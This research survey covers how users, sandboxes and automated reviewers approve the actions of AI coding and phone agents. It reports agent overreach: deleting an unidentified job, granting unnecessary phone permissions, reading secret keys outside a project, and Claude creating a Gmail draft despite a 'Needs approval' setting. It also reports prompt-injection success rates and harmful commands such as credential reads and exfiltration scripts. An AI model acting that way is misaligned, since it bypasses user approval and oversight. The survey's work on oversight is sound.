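| Reading things outside the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays cloud login keys | 35.0% |

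The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. Like `npm test`, it runs a script from the project's configuration file. In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The script was visible in the agent's history, just above the prompt, but most players either didn't read it or didn't see the danger. The game had three such commands, and players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats that sent data out or ran untrusted code.

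Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. They seem to have judged commands largely by how alarming they looked, which works for `rm -rf /` but not for `npm run analyze`.

Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while refusing at most a fifth of the harmless commands. Few people could be that suspicious at work. If one real command in 1,000 is harmful, someone who catches two thirds of the harmful commands and refuses a fifth of the harmless ones would stop something harmful with only about one refusal in 300. Real users of Claude Code and Kiro refuse about 3% of requests in total, so they are not behaving like the players.

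Threats were far more common in the game than in real work, and Wauters points out that players knew they were being tested. The game's catch rate therefore measures how well people recognize danger when they are looking for it, rather than how much they catch in ordinary work. Even as a measure of recognition it is uncertain, because the players were volunteers, many of them probably from the programmers' forum Hacker News, and they had little time for each decision. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose near the end, which might reflect fatigue or a last rush to score points.

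### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described facing a three-hour deadline and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything."

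People often overstate their caution in surveys, as they did about Android's permission list, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower than the survey suggests. Their answers about what makes them look more closely may be more useful. About 77% said they pay more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% to requests they didn't expect. These rules are sensible but give little protection against a familiar command with harmful contents.

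Approval prompts are particularly weak at protecting against risky reads. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to allow read-only access, yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A developer can follow both rules only if they can tell from the command that a file is sensitive. In Wauters's game, 45.9% of players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a settings file. The file is harmless on many computers, but some developers keep passwords in it.

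Refusing a request can also leave developers unsure whether the agent has complied. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, after which it stopped asking but kept working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

The participants came mostly from the researchers' contacts and from online communities, so people with strong views on agents may be overrepresented. The same could be true of a second survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which covered 203 developers in August and September 2026. Wu and colleagues asked each developer both how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved its actions without close review.

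How carefully developers review code seems to be a poor guide to how carefully they review commands. About half the developers carefully reviewed most or all of the code, and 61% of them often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

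The 61% includes every developer who is often lax about even one type of action, so it doesn't mean that most of them approve everything blindly. For any single type, the share of all developers who were often lax ranged from 21% (reading secrets or other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools). Wu and colleagues also note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable.

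Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless, but it suggests that more warnings about risk won't be enough to get developers to review actions closely.

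Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes to code, were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. They may just be more careful people. But developers can see exactly what has changed in a diff, while they have to predict what a command will do, so they might check a prompt more closely if it showed the command's effect.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

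Developers have another way to supervise an agent, which is to watch it work and interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people rely on this more as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

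Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a loss of interest. Instead of approving each step, experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts it less favorably, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often." Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the share of turns interrupted nearly doubles, from 5% to 9%, but remains below one in ten. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, each turn offers more chances to interrupt, so the increase may not mean they are watching more closely.

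People say they interrupt agents more often because of the quality of the work than because of danger. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reasons were that Claude needed missing technical context or a correction (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

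Watching the agent works well for catching a misunderstanding, because the agent usually takes several steps to act on it. Watching is less useful against a single harmful command, because under full automatic approval, a command that deletes a folder or uploads a password can finish before the user has read it.

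## Sandboxes and automated reviewers in coding agents

Vendors now offer two options between approving every command and turning prompts off. One is a sandbox for the agent's commands, so most of them need no prompt. The other is an automated reviewer, a model that judges tool calls in the user's place.

### Prompts only at the boundary

In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox for shell commands to Claude Code. Commands in the sandbox run without a prompt, but they can change files only in the current folder and connect only to approved network addresses. The same limits apply to any script or program a command starts. If a command tries to reach a new address, Claude Code asks the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

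At that rate, someone who used to see 100 prompts would see 16. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the figure covers or which prompts remained. But a large drop is plausible, because a coding agent does most of its work in one folder. The remaining prompts may also be easier to answer. A prompt to let the agent connect to a certain address concerns one resource, like a browser's prompt when a page requests something outside its sandbox.

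OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system typically limits Codex to the current project, with network access turned off, and Codex asks before going further. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and the other 720 (7.2%) would have interrupted a user who approved requests manually. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions would stop about 36 times. Anthropic's 84% measures the drop in the number of prompts, so it isn't comparable with this 7.2%, which is a share of actions.

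Many requests to cross a sandbox's boundary are mundane, such as a simple network call, so a badly placed boundary can bring back approval fatigue. OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary first, for example by adding a folder the agent often needs. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected network destinations in advance, blocks some others, and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's main reservation about sandboxes is that such settings take work to maintain.

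A boundary prompt also does little to protect the project itself. In most of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harm stayed inside the project folder, where a sandboxed agent can usually work without asking. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, can undo many harmful changes there, but it can't restore a file it never stored.

### How auto mode decides

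Claude Code's auto mode uses an automated reviewer, with or without the sandbox. Anthropic describes a fixed order, in which the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. Claude Code applies any standing rule that covers the action, with a few exceptions. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that would permit almost anything, such as one for every `python` command, but it keeps narrow ones.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder need no review. The exceptions are edits to certain protected files, which go to the reviewer, and the first read outside the project folder, which prompts the user.
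3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, including shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions for the agent, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has opened, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. It missed the fewest when it was shown only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

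The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check leans toward blocking, and only the actions it flags go to a slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions that destroy data, send sensitive information elsewhere, weaken security or affect shared systems. For example, it blocks the agent from deploying to a live system or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It allows the agent to install packages the project already lists and to upload code to the project's own repository.

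The reviewer also has to decide whether the user authorized the action. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job," and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the user hadn't identified that job and it could have belonged to someone else.

Users can set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push," the reviewer blocks uploads of code until the user lifts the ban. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so the ban can disappear when the program condenses a long session. A standing rule against the action avoids this problem. Approvals must be specific. Permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, has no effect unless the user names the branch.

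After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. The pause prevents an agent from trying one variation after another without anyone noticing, and it lets the user approve an action that the reviewer wrongly blocked. If nobody is there to answer, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues working.

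### Codex, Kiro and the current defaults

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." Codex keeps the same sandbox, but a second Codex agent answers most of the requests to cross the sandbox's boundary that would otherwise go to the user. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, this one sees the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools, and it can look things up. It therefore has more evidence, but also more text that could mislead it. Codex stops a turn if the reviewer refuses three requests in a row, or ten of the last fifty, within that turn.

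In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 boundary requests and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so a person would have faced three interruptions instead of 720.

Amazon's Kiro introduced "Approve for me" in November 2026. Kiro applies the user's rules first, and an Anthropic model reviews whatever they don't cover. This reviewer can allow an action, block it, or refer uncertain cases to the user. Giri and Raina report that in one week of use inside Amazon, rules handled about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the other 30%. About 97% of the reviewed actions needed no user input, the reviewer blocked under 1%, and about 2% went to the user, or about six of every 1,000 actions overall. If the reviewer blocks something in three consecutive steps, Kiro starts prompting the user again.

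As of late 2026, the three products have different defaults:

| Product | Default for a new session | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode, in the terminal and VS Code | On |
| Codex | Sandbox without network access; the user answers requests at the boundary | Optional |
| Kiro | The user's rules apply, and Kiro asks about many other actions | Optional, for paying users |

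In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November 12, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organizations with Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must turn on Auto-review in the settings before it appears in the permissions menu, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide.

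### Harm in flagged sessions

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode caught far more planted commands than people did. Anthropic also compared real manual and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had higher rates of harm the user hadn't explicitly requested at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

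These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, for example, the published rates would mean about six seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and seven in auto mode. Anthropic hasn't said how often it flagged sessions in each mode or what led to a flag.

The people and their work may also have differed. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes, so developers working on live systems, where an agent can do the most damage, may have been more likely to keep approving actions manually. Some manual sessions may also have had broad allow rules that let harmful commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sessions probably ran longer, though, which gave each one more chances to go wrong and makes their lower rate more impressive. The result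 is consistent with auto mode preventing harm but doesn't prove it.

### How often reviewers are wrong

Independent researchers have tested automated reviewers on deliberately ambiguous requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cleaning up old files, that left the exact targets or the level of risk unclear. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later used the same requests to test Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from China. Their error rates were much higher than the vendors' own:

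| Test | Reviewer | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | Auto mode | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic harmful actions and real requests | Auto-review | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Auto mode | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Auto mode | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
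| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Auto-review | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous requests | Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that someone noticed, so it may leave out subtler cases. The 0.9% for Auto-review is based on the assumption that users were right to approve the requests it refused. The figures from Yang and colleagues can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions.

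The results of Ji and colleagues cover only the actions that auto mode's reviewer saw. When all actions that changed something are counted, auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond the user's request. More than a third of all the changes were edits to files in the project folder, which the reviewer doesn't check. Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, and attribute the gap to the different kinds of task.

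Much of the problem was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands. No reviewer could have known those limits, though the user might have. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files and the reviewer approves, although the researchers' answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own.

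The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Misses fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. The reviewers blocked only 2% to 3% of acceptable actions. When the agents started over with the clearer requests, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These results are a best case because the added sentences came from the answer key. Real users may forget a limit or not think of it until something goes wrong.

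Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reliably help. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to do the detailed review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 acceptable actions in a separate set, up from 23 with its usual model.

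Even a clear request can involve a command, such as `npm test`, whose text doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox. Its reviewer then gets a short report of which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords and whether it tried to use the network. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

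Caper was tested inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's reviewer, with the same models for both. In tasks where an ordinary-looking tool secretly damaged the project, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. In a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 10.0%. These results may not match auto mode's usual performance, since neither the agent nor the reviewer used an Anthropic model. Still, the comparison is good evidence that reviewers do better when they can see what a command does. Without the report of a command's effects, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks, compared with 1% with it.

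This approach works best for changes to local files. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back an email or undo a change to a remote database, so it has to block network access during the trial run.

Vendors also test reviewers against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks for Anthropic, which then improved the reviewer, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned used attacks hidden as instructions in material the agent read. These attacks never succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode and succeeded only 0.09% of the time when Claude Code ran without a reviewer, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against Codex with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time against Codex with neither a reviewer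 nor a sandbox.

### Objections and the vendors' replies

An automated reviewer's decisions can be hard to understand or predict. Claude Code usually names the rule behind a block, such as "Data Exfiltration," without a written explanation. Most approvals come from the quick first check, which produces no reasoning to inspect. Decisions can also vary for the same action. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

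Anthropic lets users print its full list of default rules and approve another attempt at recently blocked actions from a menu. OpenAI has published the policy its reviewer follows, and the reviewer returns a written reason. Users can approve a single retry of a refused action, though the reviewer may refuse again. These measures let people check the policy and correct some mistakes, but they don't make the reviewer's judgment predictable. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

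The agent and the reviewer may also make the same mistakes, especially if they use similar models. Claude models review Claude's actions by default, and Qwen Code used one model for both jobs in tests by Yang and colleagues. OpenAI responds that its main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat a boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the request. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations partly so that the reviewer judges independently.

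Anthropic's own results suggest that separating the reviewer from the agent doesn't fully prevent them from making similar mistakes. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed, which is close to the mistake an overreaching agent makes. None of these tests measured how often an agent and its reviewer are wrong together. Combining models from different companies might reduce errors of judgment, but it can't supply missing information. In the tests of Caper, auto mode let most of the hidden damage through even though the agent and the reviewer came from different companies.

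Users lose some control as well. A reviewer can flag file deletion as risky, but often only the user knows which files they meant. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Auto mode also became the default for people who had never chosen a permission mode.

Anthropic points out that users can switch out of auto mode with a keystroke, require prompts for particular actions and forbid others, while administrators can turn the mode off. Its advice has become less cautious since March 2026, when *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments. The company still tells people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

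Cat Wu of Anthropic told the software developer Simon Willison that auto mode's risks in the main categories are "far lower than the average human reviewer." The tester experiment supports this for people busy with another task, but no published test has compared auto mode with an expert reviewing changes to their own live system.

### Agents that answer phone permission prompts

Some agents operate Android phones by tapping the screen, so they run into permission prompts designed for people. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models on 67 tasks in five apps. At the third step of each task, the researchers showed the agent an imitation Android permission prompt.

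Each task ran four times with each model, for 1,072 trials in all. One of the four prompts was for a permission the task was supposed to need, such as notifications for an alarm. The other three were for extra features. For example, while the agent was setting an alarm, the clock app might request the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice. A user might want that feature, but they had only asked for an alarm, so the researchers expected the agent to refuse or ask the user. The models granted between 25.6% and 69.2% of these unnecessary requests.

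The agents' decisions depended more on which app made the request than on the reason it gave. In one test, a calendar app requested the user's contacts "to let you share playlists," which makes no sense for a calendar. The models granted the request in 43 of 56 trials when their task involved the calendar, but in only 6 of 41 when it involved a music app. In Berke and Johnson's location experiment, people also ignored the stated reason.

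The researchers then tried two additional instructions. A short one told the agent to ask itself whether the task required the permission. A longer one had it identify the task and the permission, judge whether the permission was strictly necessary, and refuse if it wasn't. These are the shares of requests each model granted:

| Model | No added instruction: needed | No added instruction: unnecessary | Short: needed | Short: unnecessary | Long: needed | Long: unnecessary |
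|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 22.7% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | 95.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 18.2% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74.2% | 26.8% | 68.2% | 15.7% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% | 34.9% | 2.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

The long instruction almost eliminated unnecessary grants, but it also made the agents refuse many permissions they needed. For example, an agent that refuses notifications may set an alarm that never goes off. The short instruction worked fairly well for Gemini and Qwen, which still granted nearly all the permissions they needed and made about two thirds fewer unnecessary grants. With GPT-5, it cut needed grants by about half.

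The experiment used simulated prompts and only one agent framework, and Gemini, Qwen, Doubao and GPT now have newer versions. The researchers suggest separating permission decisions from the agent doing the task, much as coding agents now do with automated reviewers, but they didn't test this design on phones.

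## Standing rules, limited approvals and predicted decisions for agents

Phones gradually gained options between granting everything and granting nothing, such as allowing location access only while an app is in use, or access to a few selected photos. Researchers are now trying to give agents similarly limited permissions. Some proposals narrow what an approval covers, others involve predicting the user's answer, and one experiment has tested rules that people wrote before the agent started work.

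### From a user's policy to an enforced rule

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents on how the user states a policy, how the system derives its own rules from that policy, and how it enforces them.

Suppose a user types, "Never email attachments to anyone outside my company." A model could translate this into a rule that blocks any email with an attachment unless the recipient's address ends in the company's domain, and ordinary code could check each email against the rule. Or the system could skip the translation and have a second model read the sentence and judge each email. The 21 systems use many combinations, including these:

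| Stage | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| The user states a policy | Not at all; in ordinary language; by choosing "always," "once" or "never"; as structured rules; as program code |
| The system derives rules | A model predicts them from the user's request; a model translates the policy; a fixed procedure translates it; the system uses it unchanged |
| The system enforces them | A model judges each action; ordinary code checks each action; the user decides each time |

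Mistakes can enter at every stage. The sentence about attachments leaves unclear whether a contractor counts as outside the company. The translation might omit calendar invitations, which can also carry files. If a model judges each email, hostile text in one of them could cause a wrong decision.

Twelve of the 21 systems are designed to reduce the work of stating a policy, eleven define their rules formally, and twelve enforce their rules without having a model judge each action. None fully achieves all three goals. The goals conflict because a precise rule takes effort to write, and using a model to save that effort brings back some uncertainty. Michael and Roesner still think a system could combine all three, since several proposals already combine two.

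The commercial agents did worse on these goals. In their ordinary modes, ChatGPT, Codex, Claude and Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent for office work) relied heavily on prompts. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings, and it opened Gmail in that browser without the approval that the ordinary chat mode required.

Claude didn't always follow the permission setting the user had chosen. Its options for each Gmail action were "Always allow," "Needs approval" and "Blocked." With "Needs approval" selected for creating drafts, Claude created one without showing a prompt, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic, which may have changed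 it since. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who selects "Needs approval" expects a prompt.

### Taking back a permission

An Android user can turn off an app's access to the camera in the settings. Only six of the 21 proposed systems for agents clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those six allow changes only between sessions. Two other systems turn a user's answers into lasting rules and give the user no way to prevent or undo this.

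Commercial agents generally did better, but Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw permission within Claude Cowork once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and still had access if the user reopened it. To end that access for good, the user had to use the operating system's controls, if it had any, or uninstall the app.

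Deleting a permission may not end an agent's access if another permission overlaps with it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which users can grant narrow permissions, such as reading the calendar for July. If a user grants access to October and later to the whole year, deleting the October permission may change nothing, because the broader one still covers that month. The system leaves users to manage such overlaps themselves. An interface could instead show what the agent could still access after the deletion.

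### An approval with limits

Many agents connect to email, files and other services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Prompts for these tools often offer only "Allow once" or "Always allow," and "Always allow" covers the whole tool. Someone who chooses it for a file-search tool while working on a sales project also allows the tool to search every other folder it can reach.

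Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called Conleash that limits what such an approval covers. It describes each tool call by four properties:

- **Source:** where the data comes from, such as one file, a folder or the local disk
- **Destination:** where the data goes, such as the agent's own working memory, an internal network or the internet
- **Sensitivity:** whether the data is sensitive
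- **Effects:** whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs something

For sources on the computer, one file is narrower than its folder, and the folder is narrower than the local disk. An internal network is narrower than the internet. A new call falls within an earlier approval only if it is no broader in any of the four properties:

call ≤ approval if and only if source ≤ source′, destination ≤ destination′, sensitivity ≤ sensitivity′ and effects ≤ effects′,

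where the marked terms belong to the approval. For effects, "≤" means that the approval includes every effect of the call, so permission to read and write includes permission to read.

Suppose the agent wants to read `/project/sales/prices.csv`. The user can allow this once, or always allow reading that file, its folder or some wider area. The user chooses the folder. Conleash saves an approval to read ordinary data from `/project/sales/` into the agent's working memory, and then treats later calls as follows:

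| Later call | What exceeds the approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/project/sales/discounts.csv` | Nothing | Runs without a prompt |
| Read `/project/legal/contract.txt` | Source: a different folder | Prompt |
| Search `/home/` | Source: wider than the folder | Prompt |
| Delete `/project/sales/prices.csv` | Effects | Prompt |
| Read `/project/sales/.env`, which contains passwords | Sensitivity | Prompt |
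| Email `prices.csv` to a customer | Destination and effects | Prompt |

If the user had approved only the one file, reading `discounts.csv` would also have caused a prompt. If the user had approved the whole local disk, the agent could have read the contract and searched `/home/`, but the last three calls would still have caused prompts.

Users can also type prohibitions, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients, and no approval overrides them. Conleash tracks sensitive data as it moves between tools. If the agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive, Conleash treats the archive as sensitive too.

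A model assigns the four properties to each call, and ordinary code then compares them with the user's approvals and prohibitions. The comparison is predictable, but the model's labels may not be. If the model labels a password file as ordinary data, the code will apply the wrong approval.

### How well the limits worked

Li and colleagues first tested Conleash on 984 sequences of tool calls, mostly written by a model and then reviewed by the researchers. It made the right decision on 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It let through 98.3% of the calls that fell within the user's approvals and stopped 99.4% of those that needed a prompt or a refusal. It got every step right in 96.1% of the sequences that used one service, but in only 82.6% of those that used several.

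The researchers derived the correct answers by simulating Conleash's own procedure, so the test measures how reliably the software applies its scheme, but not whether users would set the same limits.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the user had already approved. Conleash caught 278 of them (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and "Always allow" caught none. Auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, so Li and colleagues don't consider its result a failure. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless or even necessary.

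Those 278 catches also mean that Conleash would have interrupted these developers on at least 19% of tool calls, which is a lot for someone who already clicks through prompts. The software was slow too, because the model took an average of 4.69 seconds to label each call, although the comparison took only 8.2 milliseconds. Li and colleagues suggest doing the labeling in advance where possible.

Sixteen people then each did three tasks with Conleash and three with an ordinary interface that offered "Allow," "Deny" and "Always allow." In four of the six tasks, the agent did what it was told and then did something it hadn't been told to do. For example, after fixing a bug, it read a secret key outside the project.

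People chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary interface. The approvals saved in Conleash then covered 41.9% of tool calls. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred Conleash, and the other had no preference. Participants also typed 48 prohibitions, and the system applied 45 correctly. It couldn't interpret a few vague ones, such as "don't touch my photos."

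People were willing to grant narrow permissions that last, which is encouraging. But the reported results cover which approvals people chose and how they felt about them, not how often they refused when the agent went too far. The preferences may also be exaggerated, since one of the researchers moderated every session by video call.

Conleash can't yet limit an approval by time, such as "allow for today." Phones have had "Only this time" for years.

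### Predicting the user's answer

A system that could predict users' answers could skip many prompts. On phones, predictions based on people's past answers matched their later wishes better than reusing their first answer did. Agents make prediction harder because they handle many more kinds of data, including kinds that didn't exist when the system was trained.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as booking a flight or preparing taxes. For each piece of data, they chose whether to share or withhold it, and whether to do so always or just this time. In five questions, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

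People's answers depended on the context, as the theory of contextual integrity would suggest. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Even within travel, people were less willing to give lasting access to files stored online, which included passport scans, than to a calendar.

The researchers combined two methods to predict these answers. They gave a language model the person's earlier answers, along with facts such as age, education and attitude to privacy. They also used collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, to find people with similar answers and see what they had chosen. The combined system was right 85.1% of the time.

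The baseline for that figure is 69.3%, the accuracy a system would have had by allowing everything, because people allowed access in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. With no earlier answers from the person, the researchers' system was slightly less accurate, at 66.9%. Answers about one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

Wu and colleagues also tested the system only on decisions that people had marked "always" or "never," leaving out "just this time" answers. On average, people chose "always" or "never" for less than half of the requests. The test therefore covered only settled preferences, which are probably easier to predict.

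The system's most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of requests. A cautious product would have to prompt the user for the other three quarters. If it predicted every answer instead, it would grant 15.2% of the requests that the user wanted to refuse permanently. A wrongly granted request, such as one for a tax number, can be much worse than an unnecessary prompt.

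Accuracy also varied widely among people. The system was right more than 90% of the time for about a third of them, but only 49% of the time for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. People like this are the hardest to predict, though they have the most to gain from contextual permissions.

Even a perfect prediction of someone's answers can reproduce their mistakes. When people wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Salerno and colleagues also warn that a series of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that learns from a tired user's clicks would keep approving the same way after the user has rested.

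### Turning one answer into a general rule

A system can also infer a general rule from a single answer. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing ways of involving users in an agent's permissions. It tests six designs, including one that generalizes in this way, in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. Yan (2026) summarizes the result in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, writing that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

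Brigham and colleagues describe an agent that receives an email asking for the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative. If the user says yes to a cousin, the agent could take that as permission to send the details to only that cousin, to anyone who mentions the reunion, or to anyone who asks for an event's details. Conleash partly avoids this ambiguity by having the user choose how far the approval extends.

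Across the six designs, input from users significantly improved privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the effort users spent on decisions. No design was best in every situation. The simulated users included some realistic behavior, such as permission fatigue, but a simulation can't reveal habits its designers didn't think of.

### An experiment with standing rules

Yan tested whether people protect themselves better when they write rules in advance. The 113 participants didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant as it attempted 18 actions during one day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were necessary for what the user had requested, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

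The participants used one of three systems:

- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated reviewer.** A model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. It couldn't refuse anything itself.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

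Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions. These were the results:

| | Every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

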